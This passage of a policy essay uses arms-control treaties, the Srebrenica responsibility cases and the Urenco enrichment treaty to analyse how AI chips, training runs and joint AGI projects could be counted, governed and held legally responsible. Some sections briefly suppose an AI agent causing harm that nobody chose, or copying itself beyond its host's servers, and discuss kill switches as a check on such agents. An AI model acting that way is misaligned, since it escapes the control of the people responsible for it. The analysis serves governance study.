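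This last condition helped keep the adapted treaty from entering into force. Russia had troops in Georgia and Moldova against the wishes of both governments, and it promised in Istanbul to withdraw forces from both countries. NATO's members refused to ratify the treaty until Russia kept that promise. Russia and three other former Soviet republics approved the treaty, but the obsolete group ceilings remained legally binding.

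### The record up to 2026

Russia suspended its participation in the 1990 treaty in December 2007, complaining that NATO had enlarged without ratifying the new one. NATO's members stopped sharing treaty data with Russia in 2011. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and NATO's members then suspended the treaty. Russia and NATO have had no working limit on tanks since then.

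The nuclear treaties have also ended. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. New START, a 2010 treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026.

Russia has returned to the Soviet demand, dropped in the 1980s, that arms control take British and French forces into account. Zubenko found that Russia hardly mentioned these forces in the early 2000s, when Britain and France were reducing them. When President Obama proposed a further cut of up to a third in 2013, Russian officials answered that other nuclear states would have to be involved. They called for multilateral talks again after both sides had reached the New START limits in 2018, and when Russia suspended the treaty in 2023.

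Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador to international organisations in Vienna, said in December 2023 that Britain and France had to take part in talks on a successor to New START because they coordinated closely with the United States in NATO. Neither country was interested in joining them, and no treaty limited their forces when New START expired.

#### Whether Russia has a better case now

Russia has a stronger numerical case for counting British and French warheads than the Soviet Union had, because uncounted allied forces matter more as the limits on other countries fall. Outside estimates in 2025 gave France about 290 warheads and Britain about 225. Some of these were in storage, so the figures are not directly comparable with New START's count, but their total is about a third of that treaty's limit for one side. The same 515 warheads would have been less than a tenth of START's 1991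 limit of 6,000.

The United States may also have strengthened the Russian argument by asking for limits on China. American officials worry about having to deter Russia and China at once. Zubenko points out that signing a treaty based on this worry would mean accepting that states which might act together should be counted together. Russia could then apply that principle to NATO, whose members, unlike Russia and China, have a formal duty to defend one another.

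But Russia has rarely explained how a common limit would work. It would have to propose a number for NATO and decide whether the United States could give up warheads so that Britain could have more. It would probably also have to discuss its large stock of short-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not count. Without these details, it is hard to tell, much as in the 1970s, whether Russia wants a common limit or a reason to avoid further cuts.

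### Three ceilings for the allies' chips

Suppose a treaty limited AI chips in each of these ways. The numbers are invented, and the territorial case assumes that B and C have moved all their chips to A.

| Ceiling | What counts | Result for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for each state | Chips the state owns | All comply, with 7,500 between them |
| 6,000 for the group | Chips all the members own | 1,500 too many |
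| 4,000 on one state's territory | All chips in A, whoever owns them | 3,500 too many |

#### Evasion

The national ceiling is the easiest to evade. A is at its limit, but D owns no chips. If D bought 3,000 and joined the pool, the allies would have 10,500 without any state exceeding its limit. Country allocations in the American AI Diffusion Rule had the same weakness. A clause like Article XII of SALT II might stop A from paying for D's chips, but inspectors would have to show that A was avoiding its own limit rather than helping an ally.

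Under a fixed group ceiling, the allies would have to fit D's chips into the same 6,000 if D joined. They could still leave D out of the group formally and rent its chips, so the treaty would need to define the group by who trains AI models together as well as by who has signed an alliance.

The territorial ceiling works only while the chips are in one place. If B and C take their chips home, no territory has more than 3,000, and the allies can still train the same model over slow network links. Location matters much more for tanks, because an army has to bring them to the front before it can attack. Chips in A can serve B without moving, so a territorial ceiling helps inspectors know where to look but does little to limit what the allies can do together.

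#### A member leaving

Under the national ceiling, B can leave the pool without affecting anyone's limit. It takes its 2,800 chips and its own allowance of 3,000.

A group ceiling is more fragile because members can leave. Suppose the allies cut their holdings in proportion, to 2,400 chips for A, 2,240 for B and 1,360 for C, and B then joins a rival group that already has 6,000. If B's chips still counted in its old group, as Poland's tanks did, A and C would be limited to 3,760 and the rival group would have 8,240. The treaty could avoid this by applying the ceiling of 6,000 to each group's current members. A and C could then replace B's chips, and the rival group would have to remove 2,240. But if B left without joining another group, no limit would cover its chips, so a treaty with group ceilings also needs national ones.

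In the territorial case, the host could leave and keep its allies' chips. If all 7,500 chips were in A, it could keep the 4,500 that belong to B and C. The former Soviet republics similarly took over much of the army equipment on their soil. A territorial ceiling of 4,000 would limit A's gain to 1,000 chips, which may be the best reason for allies to accept one.

None of these ceilings affects who keeps the finished model.

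#### Fairness to a rival

A rival without allies would have good reason to reject the national ceiling. It could own only 3,000 chips while the pool had 7,500, so in 90 days it could train a model with only 40% as much compute as the pool could use. Like Semenov, it might demand compensation, here in the form of a 7,500-chip limit for itself.

The group ceiling is fairer if the treaty treats the rival as a group of one and allows it 6,000 chips. The drafters would have to exempt the rival from any limit on a single state's share, because a rule like the one for tanks would cap it at about 4,000. B and C would raise the same objection as Britain and France, since every chip A bought would leave fewer for them. They might accept if the treaty guaranteed each of them a minimum. The 1990 treaty left the members of each group to arrange this themselves.

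Equal territorial ceilings favour the pool. If each territory can hold 4,000 chips, the rival has room for 4,000 in its one territory, while A, B and C could place up to 12,000 across their three unless another rule limited what they owned.

Temporary exceptions would need particular care. A tank sent to an ally for two months adds nothing to that ally's forces after it is withdrawn. But if the treaty let B and C lend their chips to A for two months, the pool could use about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, which the allies would keep after the chips were returned.

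## Srebrenica: responsibility for a multinational force

Arms control treaties such as the CFE settle whose limit a tank counts against, but not who is responsible if an army lends the tank to an ally and the crew kills civilians. That depends on the law of international responsibility, which Dutch courts applied to a battalion of United Nations peacekeepers at Srebrenica, in Bosnia. In July 1995, the battalion made about 350 men leave its compound, and Bosnian Serb forces then killed them. The Netherlands had supplied the soldiers, but the UN commanded them.

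A, B and C could face a similar dispute if C used the joint model to do harm while A stored the weights. The law on peacekeepers offers several ways to resolve it. But that law assigns responsibility after an act has happened, while a limit on chips or training has to apply before the act.

### A Dutch battalion under UN command

The UN Security Council declared Srebrenica a safe area in April 1993 and soon added five other enclaves. According to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019), the commander of the UN force estimated that he needed about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks on them, but the Council chose a "light option" of around 7,600, which relied on the threat of air power. The Dutch battalion (Dutchbat) arrived in Srebrenica in March 1994.

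According to Opinio Juris' *Supreme Court Decision Rendered in Dutchbat Case* (2013), the Netherlands transferred command and control of the battalion to the UN but kept disciplinary powers and criminal jurisdiction. The UN could therefore give the soldiers orders, but only the Netherlands could punish them for refusing. A request for air support had to pass through UN headquarters in Tuzla, Sarajevo and Zagreb, the force commander and the UN's special envoy, and NATO also had to approve it. Any one of them could prevent a strike.

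Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica on 11 July 1995, and thousands of refugees fled to Dutchbat's compound at nearby Potočari. Dutch generals and the UN commander agreed to evacuate the refugees and the battalion, and the Dutch government began to send its own instructions. On 13 July, Dutchbat made the last refugees leave the compound, although it had received reports of crimes against men among the refugees. Dutchbat's officers could have let them stay, and their UN commanders or the Dutch government could have ordered the officers to do so.

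### The Nuhanović judgment

Hasan Nuhanović worked at the compound as a UN interpreter. Dutchbat let him stay but sent his family away, and Bosnian Serb forces killed his father and brother. He sued the Netherlands, as did the family of Rizo Mustafić, an electrician who had worked for the battalion.

A district court rejected the claims in 2008 because the Netherlands had transferred operational command to the UN. The Hague Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2011. It asked whether the UN or the Netherlands had ordered the expulsion and, if neither had, which of them had the power to prevent it. The court found that the Netherlands had that power because Dutchbat would have obeyed an instruction from The Hague to let the men stay. Nollkaemper, in *Dual Attribution*, describes this as a test of effective control that diverged from earlier case law.

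The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in September 2013. As the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Case Watch* explains, the court held that the acts of a national unit serving under an international organisation may be attributable to the state, the organisation or both, depending on who has factual control over the specific conduct. The Netherlands could have such control without overriding the UN's chain of command, and the court did not have to decide whether the UN had it too. Opinio Juris notes that this part of the decision departs from the advisory opinion the court had received in May.

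The Dutch government had also asked the judges to show restraint in reviewing a peacekeeping operation. According to the International Crimes Database's *The State of the Netherlands v. Hasan Nuhanović*, the court refused because such restraint would have left almost nothing to review. It accepted that judges must take into account that decisions in a war are made under great pressure.

Attributing the expulsion to both the UN and the Netherlands mattered because the families could not sue the UN. The Dutch Supreme Court had ruled in 2012 that the UN was immune from Dutch courts, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted this. If the expulsion had been attributed to the UN alone, the families would have had nobody to sue. Allies that set up their AI pool as an international organisation with immunity could leave victims in the same position.

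### The 2019 judgment

A foundation called the Mothers of Srebrenica brought a much wider case. It claimed that Dutchbat had done too little to defend the enclave and had then helped the Bosnian Serbs separate the men from the other refugees.

The courts assigned responsibility for the battalion's conduct according to when it occurred, although the soldiers and their formal command stayed the same. *The Netherlands partially liable for losses of Mothers of Srebrenica* (2017), the Hague Court of Appeal's summary of its ruling, places Dutchbat's actions before the fall of the enclave exclusively within the UN chain of command. The Supreme Court agreed that the Netherlands was not responsible for anything Dutchbat did before 23:00 on 11 July, when the evacuation was about to begin. Even if the soldiers disobeyed UN orders during the attack, as the families argued, that did not make the Netherlands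 responsible for those acts.

The Netherlands was liable for the 350 men in the compound because Dutchbat never offered them the choice of staying. The district court had held it fully liable in 2014. The Court of Appeal reduced its liability to 30% of the relatives' losses, and the Supreme Court reduced it to 10%.

These percentages are estimates of the men's chance of survival, not shares of blame divided between the Netherlands and the UN. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands reasons in its summary, *Dutch State bears very limited liability in 'Mothers of Srebrenica' case*, that the Bosnian Serbs would almost certainly have found the men and done everything they could to remove them, and that effective international help was unlikely. The Netherlands therefore owed the relatives compensation for the loss of a 10% chance of survival.

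### Three tests of control

Dutch judges had several earlier decisions to choose from. These decisions all use the word "control", but they require different evidence.

#### Effective control

In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that paying, arming and training the contra rebels did not make the United States responsible for their crimes. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the rebels committed those crimes. An order, a plan for the operation or a commander on the spot might be evidence of such control.

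The test is strict because it applies to private groups, and states are not normally responsible for what such groups do. Dutchbat's soldiers, however, had formal ties to both the Netherlands and the UN, and at least one of the two had to be responsible for their acts. This makes it easier to justify the Hague court's question about who could have prevented the expulsion. If the ICJ had asked the same question about the contras, American money and weapons might have been enough to make the United States responsible for their acts.

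#### Overall control

The UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought the *Nicaragua* test was too strict for organised armed groups. In *Tadić* (1999), it asked whether Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army. A state has overall control if it equips or pays a group and also helps to coordinate or plan its general military activity. A prosecutor can therefore rely on budgets, staff links and joint strategy, and does not need evidence of an order for each crime.

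The ICJ rejected this test for state responsibility in 2007, in a case about the Srebrenica massacre. It applied the effective control test instead and found that the killings were not Serbia's acts. But Serbia had broken a separate duty to prevent genocide, because it had influence over the Bosnian Serbs and did nothing. The court awarded no compensation, since nobody had shown that action by Serbia would have prevented the massacre. The Dutch Supreme Court, by contrast, quantified a similar uncertainty.

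#### Ultimate authority

*Behrami* (2007) concerned a boy in Kosovo killed when an unexploded NATO bomb went off. His family blamed French troops in the NATO-led peacekeeping force for failing to clear the site. The European Court of Human Rights declined to hear the case. It reasoned that the Security Council had authorised the force and kept "ultimate authority and control", so the troops' conduct was attributable to the UN even though NATO commanded them day to day.

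The proof needed for this test is mostly in the text of a resolution that delegates power and requires reports. The test is easy to apply, but it moves responsibility away from the people who could have acted, and it would have protected the Netherlands from all responsibility.

In *Al-Jedda* (2011), decided two days after the Hague appeal ruling, the same European court ruled on the detention of a man whom British troops had held in Iraq for over three years. The Security Council had authorised the multinational force there. The court found that the Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the troops, so the detention was attributable to Britain. It added that soldiers' acts can still be attributed to the states that sent them when the UN has authorised the force.

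### Lent forces, helpers and shared harm

The International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts, has written two sets of articles on responsibility, for states in 2001 and for international organisations in 2011. The articles are not treaties, but courts use them widely. Under Article 7 of the 2011 set, a unit lent to an organisation acts for that organisation if the organisation has effective control over the specific conduct. The Dutch Supreme Court applied this article in 2013. Article 16 of the 2001 set makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another state to break a rule that binds both. When several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, Article 47 lets the victim pursue each of them, but it cannot recover more than it lost.

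The articles give little guidance on how to divide the damage. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) proposes 15 principles to fill this gap. Academic lawyers wrote them, and they are not legally binding. They apply when several states or organisations commit wrongful acts that contribute to one indivisible injury. Each must then repair the whole injury, unless its part was negligible, and may afterwards recover money from the others.

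This differs sharply from the Dutch result. The commentary to the principles notes that the judges took their percentages from Dutch rules on risk, which have no equivalent in international law. It suggests that the men's deaths could be an indivisible injury to which the Netherlands, the UN and the Bosnian Serbs all contributed, in which case the Netherlands might have owed the relatives full compensation. That depends largely on whether the injury is the deaths or only the lost chance of survival. The principles would not formally cover the Bosnian Serbs, who had no recognised state.

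Nollkaemper and colleagues also make it easier to prove that a state helped. The ILC's commentary requires that the helper intended to facilitate the wrongful act, but they would accept proof that it "knew or should have known" the circumstances, because states usually keep their intentions secret. A state that shares intelligence about people in a third country could not plead ignorance if the recipient had a record of unlawful drone strikes there.

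States can be responsible for the acts of a joint body they belong to, even without proof that they controlled or helped it. Australia, New Zealand and Britain once governed the island of Nauru through an authority that was not a separate legal person. It was a *common organ*, so its acts were acts of all three states. An organisation with its own legal personality, however, is normally responsible for its own acts.

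### When the shared model causes harm

Suppose A and C approve the joint model for a new use, defending their computer networks. C's officials then tell the model to attack a rival's supply system, and the attack also shuts down hospitals in a neutral country. The model runs on A's servers. A's operators can see what it is doing and could switch it off, but they don't. B knows nothing about the attack.

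C's responsibility is easy to establish. Its officials gave the instruction, and a state answers for its officials even when they exceed their authority. The neutral country therefore doesn't need a test of control to hold C responsible, and C isn't excused because it broke the pool's agreement. The table applies the tests to A.

| Test | What the neutral country has to prove about A | Likely result |
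|---|---|---|
| Effective control, *Nicaragua* | A directed this attack | A is not responsible |
| Power to prevent, Hague appeal ruling | A could have stopped this attack | A is responsible |
| Overall control, *Tadić* | A equips the model and helps to plan its general use | A is probably responsible |
| Ultimate authority, *Behrami* | No separate organisation kept final authority over the model | Depends on how the allies set up the pool |
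| Aid or assistance, ILC Article 16 | A knew of the attack and meant its servers to help | Uncertain |
| Aid or assistance, *Guiding Principles* | A knew or should have known what its servers were doing | A is responsible |

*Tadić* is hard to apply here, because the tribunal was considering an army with ranks and a general staff. The rows on assistance fit the facts better. In 1986, Britain let American aircraft take off from British bases to bomb Libya, and Libya accused Britain of sharing in a wrongful act. Britain answered that the United States was lawfully defending itself. A could make the same argument, but it would fail if the attack on the hospitals was illegal.

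A's inaction could also be wrongful in itself. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the ICJ held Albania responsible for damage to British warships from mines in its waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, so it didn't have to decide who had laid them. A government that sees an attack being launched from its own data centre and does nothing is in a similar position. To prove this claim, the neutral country would need A's server logs, which A has a strong reason to withhold. A treaty could require hosts to keep such logs and hand them over.

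B's position depends almost entirely on the pool's legal form. If B took no part and another ally operated the model, the attack is not attributable to B under any of the tests. If the allies ran the model through a joint office with no legal personality, the attack could be attributed to B as well, just as joint conduct would have been attributed to each of the states that governed Nauru.

The amount A owes could also vary a great deal. Suppose the hospitals lose $300 million. Under the Guiding Principles, A and C would each owe the full amount, and whichever paid could claim a contribution from the other. Under the Dutch approach, A would owe $30 million if its operators had a 10% chance of stopping the attack in time. That would give A a reason not to build a reliable off switch, because it would owe less if its operators had a lower chance of stopping the attack. A treaty could remove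 this incentive by requiring a reliable off switch.

### Whether an AI agent's acts belong to a state

The example treats the model as a tool that C's officials use. That becomes harder to defend if the model works as an *agent*, which plans and carries out many steps after one general instruction. In that case, it may be that nobody in C chose the hospitals or foresaw that the model would reach them.

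*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build agents that refuse to break a chosen treaty, and it reviews the debate on who is responsible if they break it anyway. Some lawyers see a responsibility gap. An agent isn't a legal person, and the International Law Commission's commentary says that every act of a state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". On a strict reading, an act that only software chose can't be attributed to any state.

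Others think the existing rules can cover AI. Haataja points out that the ILC's articles already mention "entities" as well as persons. Pacholska, writing about autonomous weapons, argues that a state's "agent" has long meant anyone through whom it acts, and that nothing in this definition excludes a machine. *Treaty-Following AI* adds that the ILC requires only "some" human action, and that deploying or prompting the AI agent would count. This answer is sensible because a state shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by removing people from its decisions, and it is hard to find an AI operation in which no official did anything.

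A state could be responsible for an AI agent's conduct if the agent is an organ of the state, if it acts under the state's instructions or control, or if the state adopts the conduct afterwards. The state answers for an organ even when the organ disobeys. *Treaty-Following AI* recommends these routes over making agents legal persons, which would put another party between the victim and the state. It also considers a special treaty with strict liability, like the one for damage by space objects, but says this would probably take too long.

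Its argument about control is more doubtful for a pool. An agent needs computing power at every moment, and whoever runs the servers can stop it at once. The article treats both facts as signs that the deploying state has effective control. This assumes that one state gives the instructions and supplies the machines, but in the example C gives the instructions and A supplies the machines. If servers and an off switch were enough, A would have effective control of everything its allies' agents did, and so might any state that operated a large public cloud. *Nicaragua* is evidence against that test, since the court did not find effective control even though the United States could have cut off the contras' money.

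The same facts better fit a different rule in *Nicaragua*, under which a group counts as part of a state if it depends on that state completely. The contras fought on after Congress stopped their military aid, whereas an agent on A's servers can't run without them unless it has copied itself elsewhere. Even so, the agent's dependence on A's electricity is a poor reason to excuse C, and attributing the agent's conduct to both states would keep C responsible.

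States could settle the point in advance with a clause, suggested in *Treaty-Following AI*, that attributes to each party the acts of any AI system deployed under its "jurisdiction or control". Among the allies, this would attribute the system's acts to A because of its territory and to C because of its instructions. Without such a clause, A would still have a general duty of care to stop serious harm to other states from its territory, but the neutral country would have to prove what A knew and what it could reasonably have done.

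### Why these tests come too late for a quota

A limit on AI raises a different question: whose quota do the chips or the model count against? The allies have 7,500 chips and a model trained with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP from the day they finish training. No attack has happened by then, so a test of who controlled the attack cannot be applied. Even a year later, the test would attribute one attack to A or C without assigning the chips to either.

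Control over specific conduct is also a poor basis for a count because it can change quickly. Dutchbat's acts became attributable to the Netherlands at 23:00 on a particular night, and the courts did not settle this until 2019. A register of chips has to be right on the day an inspector reads it. The ownership tests in American export controls and the voting rules examined in the nuclear debates at least rely on documents that exist beforehand.

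The law of responsibility also provides no way to add up the allies' shares. Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^25 FLOP, and allies A, B and C exceed that limit by training a model together. The total would still have been 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP without A alone or without B alone, and 1.8 × 10^25 without C alone. A court that asked of each member whether the limit would have been exceeded without that member would have to answer yes every time, so it would find that no single member caused the excess.

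Nollkaemper and colleagues discuss a better test for such cases, which is whether a contribution belongs to a set of contributions that are sufficient when taken together. The contributions of any two allies form such a set, so all three allies contributed. But they would share responsibility only if each had also broken an obligation of its own. According to the commentary, a lawful act doesn't become unlawful when it is combined with the acts of others. Each ally's share is below 10^25 FLOP, so the treaty has to make the joint run a breach.

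The Guiding Principles also cover only actual damage, although a state can be responsible for breaking a treaty even if nobody suffers. A limit on training is meant to prevent damage, so its drafters must decide before any damage occurs who has to comply.

Attributing the same chips to several states can also inflate a count. Two states can both be held responsible for one attack because the victim recovers its loss only once. But if a register attributed all 7,500 chips to each of A, B and C, its total would be 22,500. That is harmless if the figure only triggers a duty to report, but it would distort a limit on the world's total.

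One idea from this body of law, the indivisible obligation, can be applied in advance. All the parties to such an obligation fulfil or breach it together, whatever each has done individually. Nollkaemper and colleagues give this name to the joint target that the European Union, its member states and Iceland took on to cut their combined emissions by 20% by 2020. A treaty could similarly oblige A, B and C to keep their combined chips below a ceiling. If they exceeded it, all three would be in breach, and nobody would have to prove who controlled the model. C would then answer for chips that A had bought, so C would be wise to demand a veto over A's purchases before signing.

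## Urenco and proposals for a multinational AI project

In 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to enrich uranium together and gave one another vetoes like the one C would want. Their company, Urenco, still operates under that agreement. Recent proposals for a joint AI project would pool a technology that may be just as dangerous, but leave open several questions that the three governments settled in their 17-article treaty.

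### The Treaty of Almelo

About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3% to 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the isotope's share by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. A plant that makes reactor fuel can be rearranged to make material for bombs, so other states care a great deal about who runs it.

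The three governments signed their treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo, and Britain published it as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1971). The treaty allows each government, or a company it nominates, to take an equal share in the joint enterprises. The British and Dutch governments now each own a third of Urenco, and two German energy companies own the rest.

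A Joint Committee of the three governments supervises the work. Each government has one vote, and decisions must be unanimous. The committee decides on secrecy and safeguards, approves the owners of the enterprises and the sites of major plants, and can give the enterprises binding instructions. It must also approve any export of information, equipment or materials from the three countries, and any licence to use the process elsewhere.

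One government can therefore stop a sale that the other two want. In the late 1970s, the Dutch parliament held up plans to supply Brazil with fuel from Almelo because it wanted stricter controls on the plutonium the fuel would produce. West Germany, which was selling reactors to Brazil, wanted to deliver the fuel. The sale eventually went ahead, but the Germans also built their own enrichment plant at Gronau, where the Dutch parliament had less influence.

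#### Limits on the members

No member may use centrifuges commercially outside the collaboration. A government that wants to start new commercial research must first offer it to the joint enterprise, and can go ahead alone only if the enterprise has not accepted within four months. In return, the enterprise must try to fill every order from customers in the three countries. If it lacks the money to expand, it must still fill the order if the customer's side pays the shortfall.

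The rules on weapons treat the members differently. All three promised that nothing from the collaboration would help a non-nuclear state, including West Germany and the Netherlands, acquire nuclear weapons. Britain already had nuclear weapons, so the promise did not restrict its own arsenal. But the joint enterprises may not produce weapons-grade uranium for any nuclear weapons, including Britain's.

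#### Leaving

A member could not withdraw from the treaty for the first ten years, and must now give a year's notice. The governments would then negotiate over the consequences. Until they agreed on new arrangements, the leaving state would remain bound by the articles on secrecy, weapons and safeguards. This is a sensible default, because a state that leaves still knows how to build a centrifuge. Verdragenbank's *collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge process* (1970), the Dutch government's entry for the treaty, lists no termination date.

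### Euratom and inspection by territory

Because the treaty applies safeguards according to where a plant stands, nobody had to work out who controlled Urenco before sending an inspector. In 1970, the Netherlands and West Germany belonged to the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), whose inspectors check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material. Britain was not a member, so it used its own accounting system. The governments agreed to consult and exchange visits so that each could trust the others' checks.

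Britain joined Euratom in 1973 and left in 2020, when a British regulator took over the inspections. A rule based on territory could accommodate both changes, while one based on membership of Urenco would have required a new decision each time.

Euratom treats its members as a group in two further ways. The Community legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use on its territory, although the companies that hold the material may use it. Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons also signed a single safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1973, which the NPT allows states to do together. Euratom keeps the accounts of nuclear material, and the IAEA checks them and carries out its own inspections.

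The Soviet Union complained that Euratom would be inspecting itself. The IAEA's right to check Euratom's work addressed this complaint. Japan delayed ratifying the NPT until it had secured terms comparable to Euratom's.

A, B and C could copy this system. A common inspectorate would keep one register of their 7,500 chips and one total for each joint run, and an outside body would verify both. This would settle who reports the pool's numbers, but not who is in breach if the total is too high. Similarly, each Euratom member is still responsible for its own duties under the NPT.

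### Centrifuges as black boxes

The United States and France later obtained Urenco's centrifuges without being allowed to see how they work. A 1992 agreement with the US government, excerpted in *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012), set up a framework for a joint venture in the United States using the European process. Urenco opened a plant in New Mexico in 2010.

The agreement with France followed in 2005. According to the text published by the UK Government, the French company Areva intends to use the process only for non-weapons purposes. Although Areva bought half of the company that designs and builds Urenco's centrifuges, the machines reach French plants as black boxes. Plant staff run them and measure their output, but only the manufacturer's cleared personnel may see inside.

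An AI pool could try something similar by sending an ally encrypted weights on hardware that runs the model without revealing it. The protection would have to be much stronger than a centrifuge's casing, because someone who extracts the weights has a working model at once, while an engineer who learns a centrifuge's design still has to build thousands of machines. Even perfect protection would not stop the ally from distilling the model by training another one on its outputs.

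### What Abdul Qadeer Khan took

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm in 1972 that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent 16 days at the Almelo plant translating documents on a German centrifuge more advanced than the Dutch models. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, and led the enrichment programme that helped the country build nuclear weapons. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

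A Dutch court convicted A. Q. Khan in his absence in 1983, and an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not been properly summoned. Ruud Lubbers, a Dutch minister in the 1970s and later prime minister, claimed in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan.

The Joint Committee voted only on official exports, so it had no chance to block Khan's theft. Safeguards did not detect it either, because inspectors measure uranium and none was missing. The collaboration may have made the theft worse. Because the partners had merged their research, West German secrets reached Khan through a Dutch subcontractor, and the security of all three partners depended on the least secure firm any of them had hired.

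An inspectorate that counted chips and FLOP would miss the theft of a model for the same reason. A reader who commented on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a report discussed below, argued that preventing the technology from spreading might be impossible, and that this alone could make joint AI projects undesirable in general. The objection is strong against a project that shares model weights, but weaker if the alternative is several private companies with poorer security than a government would demand.

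### Three plans for a joint project

Researchers have proposed joint projects to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual or economic task as well as people. The table compares three of these plans.

| | MAGIC | US-led partnership | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | Unspecified | The partnership buys them | Unspecified; half must be in the United States |
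| Who holds the weights | The central facility, by implication | The American site, and perhaps licensed bodies in allied states | Each founding member holds an encrypted part |
| How members vote | Unspecified | The US government decides after consulting | By equity, with 52% for the United States |
| Who may deploy a model | Members, after safety checks; no procedure | The US government | The members, by a two-thirds vote |
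| What happens when a member leaves | Unspecified | It may withdraw; the consequences are unspecified | Unspecified |

#### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training above a threshold (the paper suggests 10^24 FLOP) and make cloud companies enforce the ban. MAGIC would work in a single, heavily guarded facility, cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore.

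Hausenloy and colleagues would let any state join. They want broad participation in the ban but would limit participation in the most advanced research, and results would be vetted before being shared even with scientists from member states. Members would instead receive safe products, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medicines. A small state would therefore give up its right to train large models in exchange for benefits that others define. Without a voting rule, it cannot know how much say it would have in defining them.

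The paper cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, to show that large secret projects are possible. This is a poor example because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, passed the project's bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

#### Belfield's partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge instead proposes that the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies jointly buy the next generation of chips, build a cluster in the United States and train a model there. American agencies would run the project's security. The project would begin with a pilot and grow only if the pilot went well. Once newer chips arrived, it could sell the old ones to licensed bodies in the member states.

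Belfield considers requiring unanimity, giving each state one vote, and weighting votes by contribution. He expects the United States to refuse all three for fear of gridlock or of being outvoted. It would consult its allies, but their real power would be to leave. He compares the project to the F-35 fighter, which allies helped pay for under American leadership.

That comparison should worry the allies, because in 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air defence system and kept the aircraft Turkey had already paid for. An ally's threat to leave is most effective before it has paid. Once it has paid for chips in an American data centre, it can leave but cannot take the chips with it. It might still have other leverage, since Dutch, Japanese and Korean firms supply essential parts of the chip industry.

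Once the model is trained, allies could either query it on American servers or receive its weights through a licensed body. Belfield likens the second option to an enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations. The comparison fits the first option better, because a reactor uses up its fuel, while a licensed body could copy the weights. Shipping weights is more like shipping the centrifuges. An ally that withdrew would keep its copy unless the licence required deletion.

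#### Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat was an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how Intelsat's founders divided power in 1964. They allocated votes by expected use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1%, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. But the most important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European state had to agree.

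For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Europe could delay a launch or a budget but not block it forever if the other three sided with Washington. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously. The Americans had got these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them, and in 1973 a new agreement capped their vote at 40%.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model and includes a draft treaty. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that respect the project's rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other states and to companies.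 Members would need the project's approval to train their own models above 10^27 FLOP.

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of the votes, so the United States could make them alone. The main text and the draft treaty set different rules for major decisions, which include deploying a model or releasing its weights. Both require two thirds of the votes, but only the main text also requires the support of two thirds of the founding members.

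The difference matters because companies that buy equity get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, voting equity would be at most 77% of the total, and the American share of it would be 52/77, or 67.5%. Under the draft treaty, the United States could then take major decisions alone as well. The drafters could prevent this by fixing the American share of the votes at 52%, or by keeping the second condition.

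As a separate safeguard for the weights, each of the nine founders would hold part of the encrypted model, and any six could decrypt it. Six allies could decrypt the model without the United States, although they could never outvote it on whether to release the weights. All the founders' leaders would also have access to kill switches at the data centres, but the proposal leaves open whether one leader could use them alone. Forethought intends both measures to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. However, they would have to work against the country that hosts half of the chips, and the model must be decrypted before any chip can run it.

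Like the 1964 Intelsat agreement, the draft treaty is provisional. The members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat's smaller members benefited from a similar promise, which they could rely on because satellites did not enable the United States to ignore them. AGI might enable it to ignore the smaller members of this project.

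### Exempting the project from the limit

Urenco's plants are subject to safeguards like any other civil plant in the same country, and its members' monopoly binds only the members. MAGIC, by contrast, would be exempt from a limit that binds everyone else. If that limit were 10^24 FLOP, the allies' joint run would be 23 times over the threshold, so it would be illegal for A, B and C but legal for MAGIC.

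#### The case for one project

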